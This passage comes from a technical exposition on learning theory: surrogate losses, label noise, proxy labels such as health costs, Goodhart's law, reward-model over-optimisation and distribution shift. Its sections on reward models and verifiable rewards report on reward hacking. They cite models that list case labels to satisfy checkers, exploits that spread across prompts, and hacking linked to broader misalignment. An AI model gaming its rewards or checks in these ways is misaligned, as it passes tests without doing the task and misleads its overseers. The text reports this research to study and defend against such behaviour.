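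They also show when the hinge-loss minimiser must have a low error rate. Suppose some model in the class has scores between −B and B, and a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. Its hinge loss is zero on the cases that meet the margin and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's hinge risk can't be higher, and hinge loss is never below 0–1 loss, so the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. In the θx example, B is 10 and ν is 0.1, so the limit is 110%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. If the odd 10% of cases lay at x = 2 instead, the limit would be 30%, and the minimiser, θ = 1, would err on only 10%. In the worst case, no convex loss can improve on the hinge guarantee by more than a factor of 2. For the exponential loss, the limit grows exponentially with B.

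### H-consistency bounds

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that consistency over all functions is not relevant to someone who learns with a restricted class, and sets out an alternative developed with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri. An H-consistency bound (H is their letter for the hypothesis class, our F) compares a model's error and its surrogate risk with the best values attainable in the class. This requires a correction called the minimisability gap, which exists for each loss:

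M = (lowest risk of any one model in F) − (average over x of the lowest expected loss that F can reach at x)

The second term may use a different model at every x, so the gap measures what the class loses by having to use one model for all inputs. If F contains all functions, the gap is zero. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give the general form of the bound. For the hinge loss, and a class that can produce any score at any single x, it becomes

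(error of f − lowest error in F) + M_error ≤ (hinge risk of f − lowest hinge risk in F) + M_hinge

For the model with θ = −0.1, the error is 0.80 above the lowest in the class. Some θ is right at x = 1 and another is right at x = 10, so M_error is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 and M_hinge is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. The model's hinge risk is already the lowest in the class, so the bound becomes 0.80 + 0.10 ≤ 0 + 0.99, or 0.90 ≤ 0.99. The bound holds, but it would allow almost any error rate.

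More data and better optimisation reduce only the first bracket on the right. M_hinge depends on P and F, and nothing in the training procedure lowers it. Computing it also requires knowing the label distribution at each x, which the learner doesn't know.

The bounds improve on the older theory in some cases, because the minimisability gap is never larger than the surrogate's approximation error and can be much smaller. Suppose a class can choose its score freely at each x, but only between −0.5 and 0.5. When labels are noise-free, its hinge risk stays well above the lowest possible value, so the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues leaves a large remainder. But the minimisability gap is zero, and repeating the hinge argument with the shorter interval shows that the excess error is at most twice the excess hinge risk within the class.

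Much of this research concerns how fast the bound shrinks. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) covers smooth losses such as the logistic, for which the error bound shrinks only as the square root of the surrogate term. Mohri and Zhong avoid the square root with a loss that is linear for margins between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside that range. It beat cross-entropy by 2.6% on CIFAR10 with corrupted labels. But the loss is convex with a negative slope at zero, so minimising it would also give a negative θ in the θx example.

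### Random label noise

In the earlier example, where a taster mislabels one papaya in ten at random, minimising the 0–1 loss still finds the best rule. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) ask which other losses have this property. They call a loss noise-tolerant if its minimisers under clean and noisy labels are equally accurate on clean labels.

If every label has the same chance r of being flipped, with r below 1/2, the linear model that minimises squared loss predicts the same classes as it would without noise. The noise multiplies the best weights by 1 − 2r, which is positive, so no prediction changes sign. With the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, the same noise can change the predicted classes. In one counterexample, x = 5 and x = 10 have the label −1, x = 11 has the label +1, and the score is x + b. Without noise, the logistic loss is lowest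 at b = −10.51, and all three predictions are right. If 30% of labels flip, it is lowest at b = −9.86, and the prediction at x = 10 is wrong.

Manwani and Sastry also trained linear classifiers on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and tested them on the clean labels:

| Labels flipped in training | 0–1 loss | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
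| 10% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 15 to 30%, depending on the input | 97.0% | 82.5% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

The 0–1 results needed a special search method that works for linear rules. The test flowers were the training flowers with their labels restored, so the table provides little evidence about performance on new flowers. The score with squared loss fell 2.6 points at 30% noise, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem concerns expected loss, not one small sample of flipped labels.

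The best-known failure concerns boosting, which lowers a convex loss by adding simple rules to a weighted vote one step at a time. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider every noise rate between 0 and 1/2 and a broad family of convex losses that includes the logistic and exponential. For each combination of noise rate and loss, they construct four examples that a booster classifies perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones.

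Each input is a pair (x₁, x₂), the score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and the correct label is always +1. One example is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. With the logistic loss and one label in ten flipped, the ideal score for every example is ln 9, or about 2.2. If γ = 0.01, a₁ would have to be about 220 to give the three examples near the origin that score through x₁ alone. The example at (1, 0) would then also score about 220, and each flipped label there would incur a loss of about 220.

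The loss is lowest near a₁ = 2.3 and a₂ = 18.8. The large second weight gives the example at (γ, 5γ) a score of about 0.96, but it gives the two at (γ, −γ) a score of −0.16. This trade-off lowers the logistic loss overall, although it makes half of the predictions wrong. Long and Servedio show that neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents the failure. Some boosters that combine their rules in a branching structure instead of a weighted vote tolerate the noise.

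Squared loss does not fix the problem here, although it is noise-tolerant by Manwani and Sastry's definition. With clean labels, its minimiser already misclassifies the same two of these four examples, and noise does not change that. Their definition requires only that accuracy be the same with and without noise, so a loss can satisfy it even if accuracy is poor in both cases.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure is caused by the class of linear separators, not by the loss or the algorithm. They are right that a richer class removes the failure, since it could give every example its ideal score of 2.2. But minimising the 0–1 loss would find a perfect rule within the linear class, so I think the failure comes from combining that class with a convex loss. In a linear model, the same weights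 determine both the sign of a prediction and its confidence, and a convex loss penalises errors in confidence.

### Several labels for each example

In Long and Servedio's data, the weights (1, 0) still predict the more probable label at every input after the noise is added, so the model class contains the best possible rule, but minimising the surrogate loss does not find it. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for linear models and convex margin losses. For any direction θ*, there is a distribution on which the linear rule along θ* is the best of all rules, yet every surrogate minimiser has a higher error rate and points almost at right angles to θ*. In the example above, the logistic weights are at an angle of about 83 degrees to (1, 0).

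Their remedy is to collect several independent labels for each example and train on the majority vote. With 10% noise, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9% of the time. In the example with γ = 0.01, the minimiser still misclassifies the same two examples when each has three labels. With five, it moves to about (75, 20) and classifies all four examples correctly. Cheng and Duchi prove that this works in general as the number of labels per example grows, provided that the class contains the best rule and allows scores to be scaled up, and that each input has a single most probable label. The surrogate must also be consistent over all functions and approach zero for confident correct predictions.

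Voting on each example's label matters more when there are three or more possible labels. With two labels and Gaussian inputs, logistic regression finds the right direction even if the true probabilities don't follow a logistic curve. With three or more, an arbitrarily small departure from the assumed curve can make the fitted rule differ from the best one. In simulations with three labels and 10,000 examples, the fitted rule approached the best one as Cheng and Duchi increased the number of votes per example from 1 to 1,024.

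Convex surrogates fail on some tasks even when the class contains all functions. In Cheng and Duchi's ranking task, each example records one comparison between two of k items, such as "item 1 beat item 2". Item i's standing is the sum, over all items j, of the share of j's defeats that came from i, and the aim is to rank the items by standing. With three or more items, no convex surrogate that uses single comparisons is consistent.

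The proof uses a cycle in which item 1 beats 2, item 2 beats 3 and item 3 beats 1. Each item loses to only one opponent, so every standing is exactly 1, however often each comparison occurs. A tiny change in the probabilities can put the items in any order. The minimisers of a consistent loss would have to match each of these orders, so by convexity the minimisers for the cycle must include equal scores for all three items. If "item 3 beat item 1" becomes almost the only comparison that occurs, equal scores must still minimise the loss, so in the limit they minimise it for that comparison alone. But then scoring item 3 above item 1, which is the correct order, gives no lower loss than scoring them equally.

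With at least k comparisons per example, ordinary squared loss solves the problem. The learner computes each item's standing from the observed frequencies, skips examples in which some item never lost, and fits its scores to the standings in the remaining examples. This works because the observed standings are right on average, and the average minimises squared loss.

When the model can represent the true probabilities exactly, training on every separate label makes better use of the data than aggregating the labels. Majority votes also hide disagreement among the labels. In the four-example case the first weight rose from 2.3 to 75, so the model's predictions would be nearly certain at (1, 0), where one label in ten is wrong. Apart from the ranking task, most of Cheng and Duchi's guarantees hold only in the limit of many labels per example.

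Repeated labels would not help in the θx example, where the labels contain no noise and the best rule lies outside the class. Even when labels are noisy, repeating them helps only if the labellers' mistakes are independent and the right label is the most common one. If most tasters misjudge the same kind of papaya for the same reason, a majority vote makes the wrong label more likely to be chosen.

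## Labels and rewards that stand in for the intended outcome

The outcome people care about is often slow, expensive or impossible to observe, so developers train on a proxy they can record, such as a label, score or reward. Unlike a surrogate loss, which changes how heavily training penalises each error, a proxy changes what counts as an error. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible risk on the recorded label and still fail at its task, even when the labels contain no noise and the sample is fair.

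### Health-care costs and health needs

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product of this kind. The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

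Researchers can rarely see inside such a product, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and its training label. They linked these to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and compared patients with similar scores:

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
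| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores matched later costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a check against the recorded label would have found little wrong. The discrepancy appeared only in the health data, where Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. More data would only have made the software reproduce this difference in cost more precisely.

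They then simulated a selection without the disparity by replacing the healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the training label had a smaller effect than this ideal swap. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients ranked by a new model trained to predict total costs. The share was 26.7% for a model trained on the same inputs to predict active chronic conditions. The second model's top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so it was somewhat less accurate on costs. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at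 random.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The comparison may therefore understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

### Deaths that treatment prevented

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the decision to admit someone depends on their risk without that treatment, and the data recorded deaths among patients who had received it.

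Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care but 20% would die at home, while other patients have a risk of 11% in either place. (These figures are invented.) With enough data, ERM on cross-entropy assigns patients with asthma a risk of 5%, which is correct for the recorded label. A hospital that followed the model would send home the patients who would be in most danger there.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but couldn't tell which similar patterns it had learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant patients also received unusually aggressive care.

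Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. On data from 14,199 patients, it slightly outperformed logistic regression and random forests, but its asthma curve showed the same false protection. An expert can delete or redraw that curve. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause explains why chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They could not confirm this from the data alone, because correcting the model should make it predict the recorded deaths slightly worse.

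### Extra inputs that make predictions worse

When the label is the outcome itself, giving a model more inputs can only lower the best attainable risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail with a proxy. Let y be the proxy and z the outcome that matters, and start with the best prediction of y from some basic inputs. Adding further inputs changes that prediction by an amount D, which averages zero among cases with the same basic inputs. The squared error against z then changes by

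E[D²] − 2 · E[D · z]

If the proxy y and the outcome z are the same, E[D · z] equals E[D²], so the change is −E[D²] and the extra inputs help. If they differ, E[D · y] still equals E[D²], but the extra inputs help only if E[D · z] is more than half of E[D · y]. The adjustment D must therefore track the outcome more than half as strongly as it tracks the proxy.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. If the district has little effect on offending, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could not confirm this in real felony records because nobody observes all offences, so they simulated offending instead.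 In the simulations, whether the model did better with or without the district depended on the relation they assumed between district and crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test on health data, using a synthetic version of hospital records released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs, and another without the 22 inputs that described past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

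### Old outcomes or fresh proxies

Sometimes developers do have data on the real outcome, but the data are old. An agency that places asylum seekers may care about employment over two years, which it knows only for people who arrived at least two years ago. For more recent arrivals it knows only first-year employment. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, compare three ways of predicting the two-year outcome for people arriving now:

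- Old outcomes: learn two-year employment from the older arrivals.
- Fresh proxy: learn first-year employment from the recent arrivals.
- Hybrid: use the older arrivals to learn how two-year employment depends on first-year employment and background, fill in predictions for the recent arrivals, and train on those.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and random shifts that have no consistent direction. Let κ, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the shift between the older and the recent arrivals. Leaving out a term that affects all three methods equally, and some smaller ones, the expected squared errors are

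Old outcomes: κ · (variance of the outcome given background)

Fresh proxy: (squared systematic error of the proxy) + κ · (remaining variance of outcome minus proxy)

Hybrid: κ · (variance of the outcome given background and proxy)

As an invented example, take the three variances as 1, 0.4 and 0.36, and the proxy's squared systematic error as 0.05:

| Strength of shift, κ | Old outcomes | Fresh proxy | Hybrid |
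|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.072 |

Old outcomes beat the fresh proxy only while κ is below about 0.08. The hybrid is at least as good as both, since knowing the proxy can only reduce the remaining variance. However, it can lose if the recent period was exceptional. After a pandemic year, for instance, conditions might return to what they were before, making the older data a better guide. Either simple method can also win when data is limited and shifts are very small.

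For asylum seekers in the Netherlands, the hybrid's squared error was 20 to 25% lower than that of either alternative. Bansak and colleagues also estimated how much employment would rise if the agency placed people according to each set of predictions. The estimated gain was largest with the hybrid and slightly smaller with the fresh proxy. When they weakened the proxy by shuffling half of its values, the gain from the fresh-proxy method fell sharply. The hybrid's gain fell less and was still larger than the gain from using old outcomes.

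A similar pattern appeared in the test scores of 3,033 Tennessee schoolchildren, although the researchers had created the shift themselves by shuffling pupils' background data. With a proxy that had a correlation of 0.72 with the final score, the hybrid explained more than twice as much of the variation as old outcomes did once more than half of the data was shuffled.

### Why optimisation widens the error

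Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Benchmark scores are a familiar case. The simplest version of the effect needs only random error. Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + N, where N is independent noise. Let V and N be normal with mean zero and variances σ² and τ², and define

k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The covariance between V − kU and U is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU still has mean zero once we know U. Therefore

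E[V | U = u] = k · u

If the value and the noise both have variance 1, then k is 1/2, and half of any high score is noise on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates gives these averages:

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row, so the shortfall grows only because the search is wider. In the same way, ERM tends to select models whose training error is low by chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law.

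With normal noise, the true value keeps rising with the score, so optimising the proxy is disappointing but never harmful. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common, changes this. Keep the variance of V at 1 and raise that of the noise to 3, so that k is 1/4 in the normal case. For comparison, let the noise follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails:

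| Proxy score | Expected value, normal noise | Expected value, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

An error of 10 is rare, but a value of 10 is almost impossible here, so a very high score nearly always comes from a large error. Above a score of about 3, the expected value therefore falls as the score rises. The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart at ordinary scores, the range that most validation data cover.

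### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then optimise the language model, called the policy, to score well on it. Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how far this optimisation can go before quality falls.

Human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

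They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the average gold score, measured from the initial policy's average:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

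The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in tests up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

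In one of their examples, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a passage about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But results on single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the chosen answer had a gold score of 0.55.

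Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because with that noise alone the score would keep rising indefinitely. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

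The study's main limitation is that it measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model. The gold model may share some of the proxy's errors, and comparing the two leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on people's choices. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting the training objective for response length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

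### Better reward models, early stopping and penalties

Larger reward models helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

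Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the allowed divergence from the initial policy, then

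gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and under this assumption they provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore at best pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the best of that many normal draws is roughly σ · √(2 · ln(2pM)) above average. The allowed divergence K limits the gain in a similar way, because K nats are enough to pick the best of about e^K responses. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

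Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. This is good evidence that the returns from more comparisons diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root, since ln M alone explained 99.0%. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit by only 37%. They have yet to test the law with human judges or by training a policy, since they only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model.

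Stopping early works if developers know where the gold score peaks, but the proxy score doesn't show this. Gao and colleagues' formulas can predict the peak, but fitting them requires gold scores. A common alternative is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised one but no better gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

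They also calculated what might happen if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model k times during optimisation. If the constants stay the same and the distances add together, this would raise the final gold score by β · d · ln k. They did not test this extrapolation.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a response's reward exceeds its true value by more than t with probability 1/t², so that errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 in average reward. Its divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two responses. The average true value hardly changes,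 because 99.9% of responses are the same and the rest have about average true value. If rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 500,000 nats.

With light-tailed errors, by contrast, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This fits the gradual declines Gao and colleagues observed, but future sources of reward may behave differently.

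### Rewards checked by a program

Zhu and colleagues derived their bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the learned reward model with a program such as a set of unit tests. The program can still accept wrong answers, and exploiting such flaws to raise the reward instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of problems that require a model to infer a general rule from labelled cases. Trained models often list each case's label instead, which the checker accepts.

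Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings that training tolerates error rates of up to 20% with findings that training amplifies small amounts of hacking. In the second group, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment.

How much a checker's errors matter probably depends partly on whether they follow a pattern. If the checker errs at random, like the taster who mislabels one papaya in ten, more accurate models still score higher on average. But if some trick always passes the checker, a model that relies on it gets a reward of 1 without giving any correct answers.

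*Wrong the Same Way* examines how such a trick spreads. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, rewarding an exploit on one prompt makes it more likely on others. In three training setups, hacking was higher for more universal exploits at every learning rate for which training converged. Whether hacking rose or fell during training depended on the step size. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

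Most studies infer hacking from separate tests, because nobody knows the true reward of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which models explain the decisions of executable rules, so a program can compute the true reward exactly. The researchers built seven flawed verifiers, each with a fault at one stage of the reward calculation. Training on one lenient verifier produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient verifier, built differently, led to even more hacking. The experiments used only models with 4 billion parameters and one training method, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger systems.

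One remedy is to add a second judgement to the program's, either from a reward model or from a language model that checks whether the answer fulfils the request. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), this requires extra memory and computation throughout training. The added judge is also another proxy that training can exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing a portion of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training updates. In simple one-step decision problems, this reduced hacking and raised correctness.

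Hacking is difficult to measure in realistic tasks because human experts or language models must read records of what the system did, and they can miss things. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known exploits in the test environment, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a program can detect every use of them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to tasks on a computer's command line. The counts are exact for the planted exploits but omit any exploits the designers did not think of.

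## Deployment data that differ from training data

A model trained with the right loss, labels that record the real outcome and a large sample can still fail when people use it on cases from a different distribution. Biased recording, as in the fruit survey, is one cause of this difference. In that case, a selection probability connects the training distribution P to the target distribution Q, and a researcher may be able to estimate that probability. No comparable selection probability connects one hospital's patients to another's, or last year's customers to next year's, so a guarantee needs some other assumption about how far P and Q can differ.

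### Which part of the distribution changes

We can split the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | p(y given x) | The next island grows more green papayas, but green ones are tasty as often as before | Stays the same |
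| Label | p(y) | p(x given y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same | Usually changes |
| Concept | p(y given x) | Often p(x) | The next island's variety is ripe while still green | Changes |

The last column describes the best predictor when the model class is unrestricted. The best model in a restricted class can still change under covariate shift, as the best constant prediction did in the fruit survey.

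Label shift changes the best predictor through Bayes' rule. If a symptom is 20 times as common in people with flu as in people without it, a patient with the symptom has a 17% chance of having flu when 1% of patients have flu, and a 69% chance when 10% do. A rule that minimises errors should therefore switch its prediction for these patients from no flu to flu. Concept shift always changes the best probabilities, but it changes the rule with the fewest errors only where a different label becomes the most probable.

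Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse in practice. Label shift usually changes both p(x) and p(y | x), so it can look like either of the others. Unlabelled data cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged, regardless of sample size.

### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error rate on Q for two-label classification without assuming any one kind of shift. Write e_P(f) and e_Q(f) for the error rates of f on the two distributions. Every f in the class F satisfies

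e_Q(f) ≤ e_P(f) + Δ + λ

Δ = max over f, f′ in F of |Pr_P(f ≠ f′) − Pr_Q(f ≠ f′)|

λ = min over f in F of (e_P(f) + e_Q(f))

Δ is the largest amount by which the disagreement between two models in F can change from P to Q. (It is half of what the paper calls the divergence.) λ is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that a single model can achieve.

Suppose the newcomer's papaya rule misclassifies 5% of the fruit at home, and the rate at which any two rules disagree differs by at most 20 percentage points between home and the next island. The best compromise rule misclassifies 1% of papayas at home and 2% on the island, so λ is 3%. The bound on the newcomer's error on the island is then 5% + 20% + 3% = 28%.

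The proof compares the newcomer's rule with the compromise rule. At home, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 1% = 6% of papayas. On the island, they disagree on at most 6% + 20% = 26%. When the newcomer's rule is wrong there, either it disagrees with the compromise rule, which happens on at most 26% of papayas, or both rules are wrong, which happens on at most 2%. Its error rate on the island is therefore at most 26% + 2% = 28%.

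Δ doesn't depend on labels, so a researcher can estimate it from unlabelled papayas. One way is to mix equal numbers of papayas from both markets and train a classifier to tell which market each came from. If the best classifier of the required form is right 60% of the time, Δ is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 points. A precise estimate takes many papayas. For rectangles, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 36 points with 10,000 unlabelled papayas from each market, and about 4 points with a million.

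Δ also depends on the class F. It is zero if F contains only constant predictions and grows as F gets richer. If a flexible network can produce disagreements that separate the two sources perfectly, Δ is 100 points and the bound is vacuous, even if the trained model does very well on Q.

### The term that needs labels

Computing λ requires labels from Q, because λ includes the compromise rule's error rate on Q. Someone with plenty of those labels could measure e_Q(f) directly and would hardly need the bound. So in practice people assume that λ is small.

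A few labels from Q help in training. Ben-David and colleagues weight the error rate on these labels by α and the error rate on the original sample by 1 − α. Ignoring sampling error, this weighted error differs from e_Q(f) by at most (1 − α)(Δ + λ). With α at one half, the 23 points in the example shrink to 11.5, but the small sample from Q adds noise. When they classified the sentiment of reviews, intermediate weights did better than using either sample alone or counting every example equally.

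Without target labels, a learner can estimate only e_P(f) and Δ, and a popular family of methods aims to reduce both. In these methods, a network learns a representation of its inputs that predicts the training labels well but that a second network cannot use to identify which distribution an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as what the divergence term means in practice.

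But λ can rise at the same time. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises from zero to its maximum. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors on either set, so λ starts at zero.

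If the representation now adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No classifier can then tell them apart, so Δ is zero. But each point has one label in training and the other in deployment. Any rule's error rates in training and deployment therefore add up to 100%, so a rule that makes no errors in training gets every deployment case wrong.

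A milder version of this conflict occurs whenever the label proportions differ. Suppose 10% of papayas at home are tasty and 50% on the next island. If the model can't distinguish the two sets of fruit, it labels the same share s as tasty in both places. Its error rate is then at least |s − 10%| at home and |s − 50%| on the island, so the two rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum for methods of this kind, and their experiments on real data agree with it.

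### What no learner can do

Some weaker assumptions are not enough for a learner to succeed on Q, even if it also has unlabelled cases from Q. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for covariate shift combined with either a small Δ or a small λ.

A simplified version of their example has 2,000 points in a row. Training cases come from the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and deployment cases come from the even-numbered points, which all have label 1. Covariate shift holds because each point has only one label. The class contains the rules that predict 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Any two such rules disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so Δ is at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet ERM learns to predict 0 everywhere, so it is wrong about every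 deployment case.

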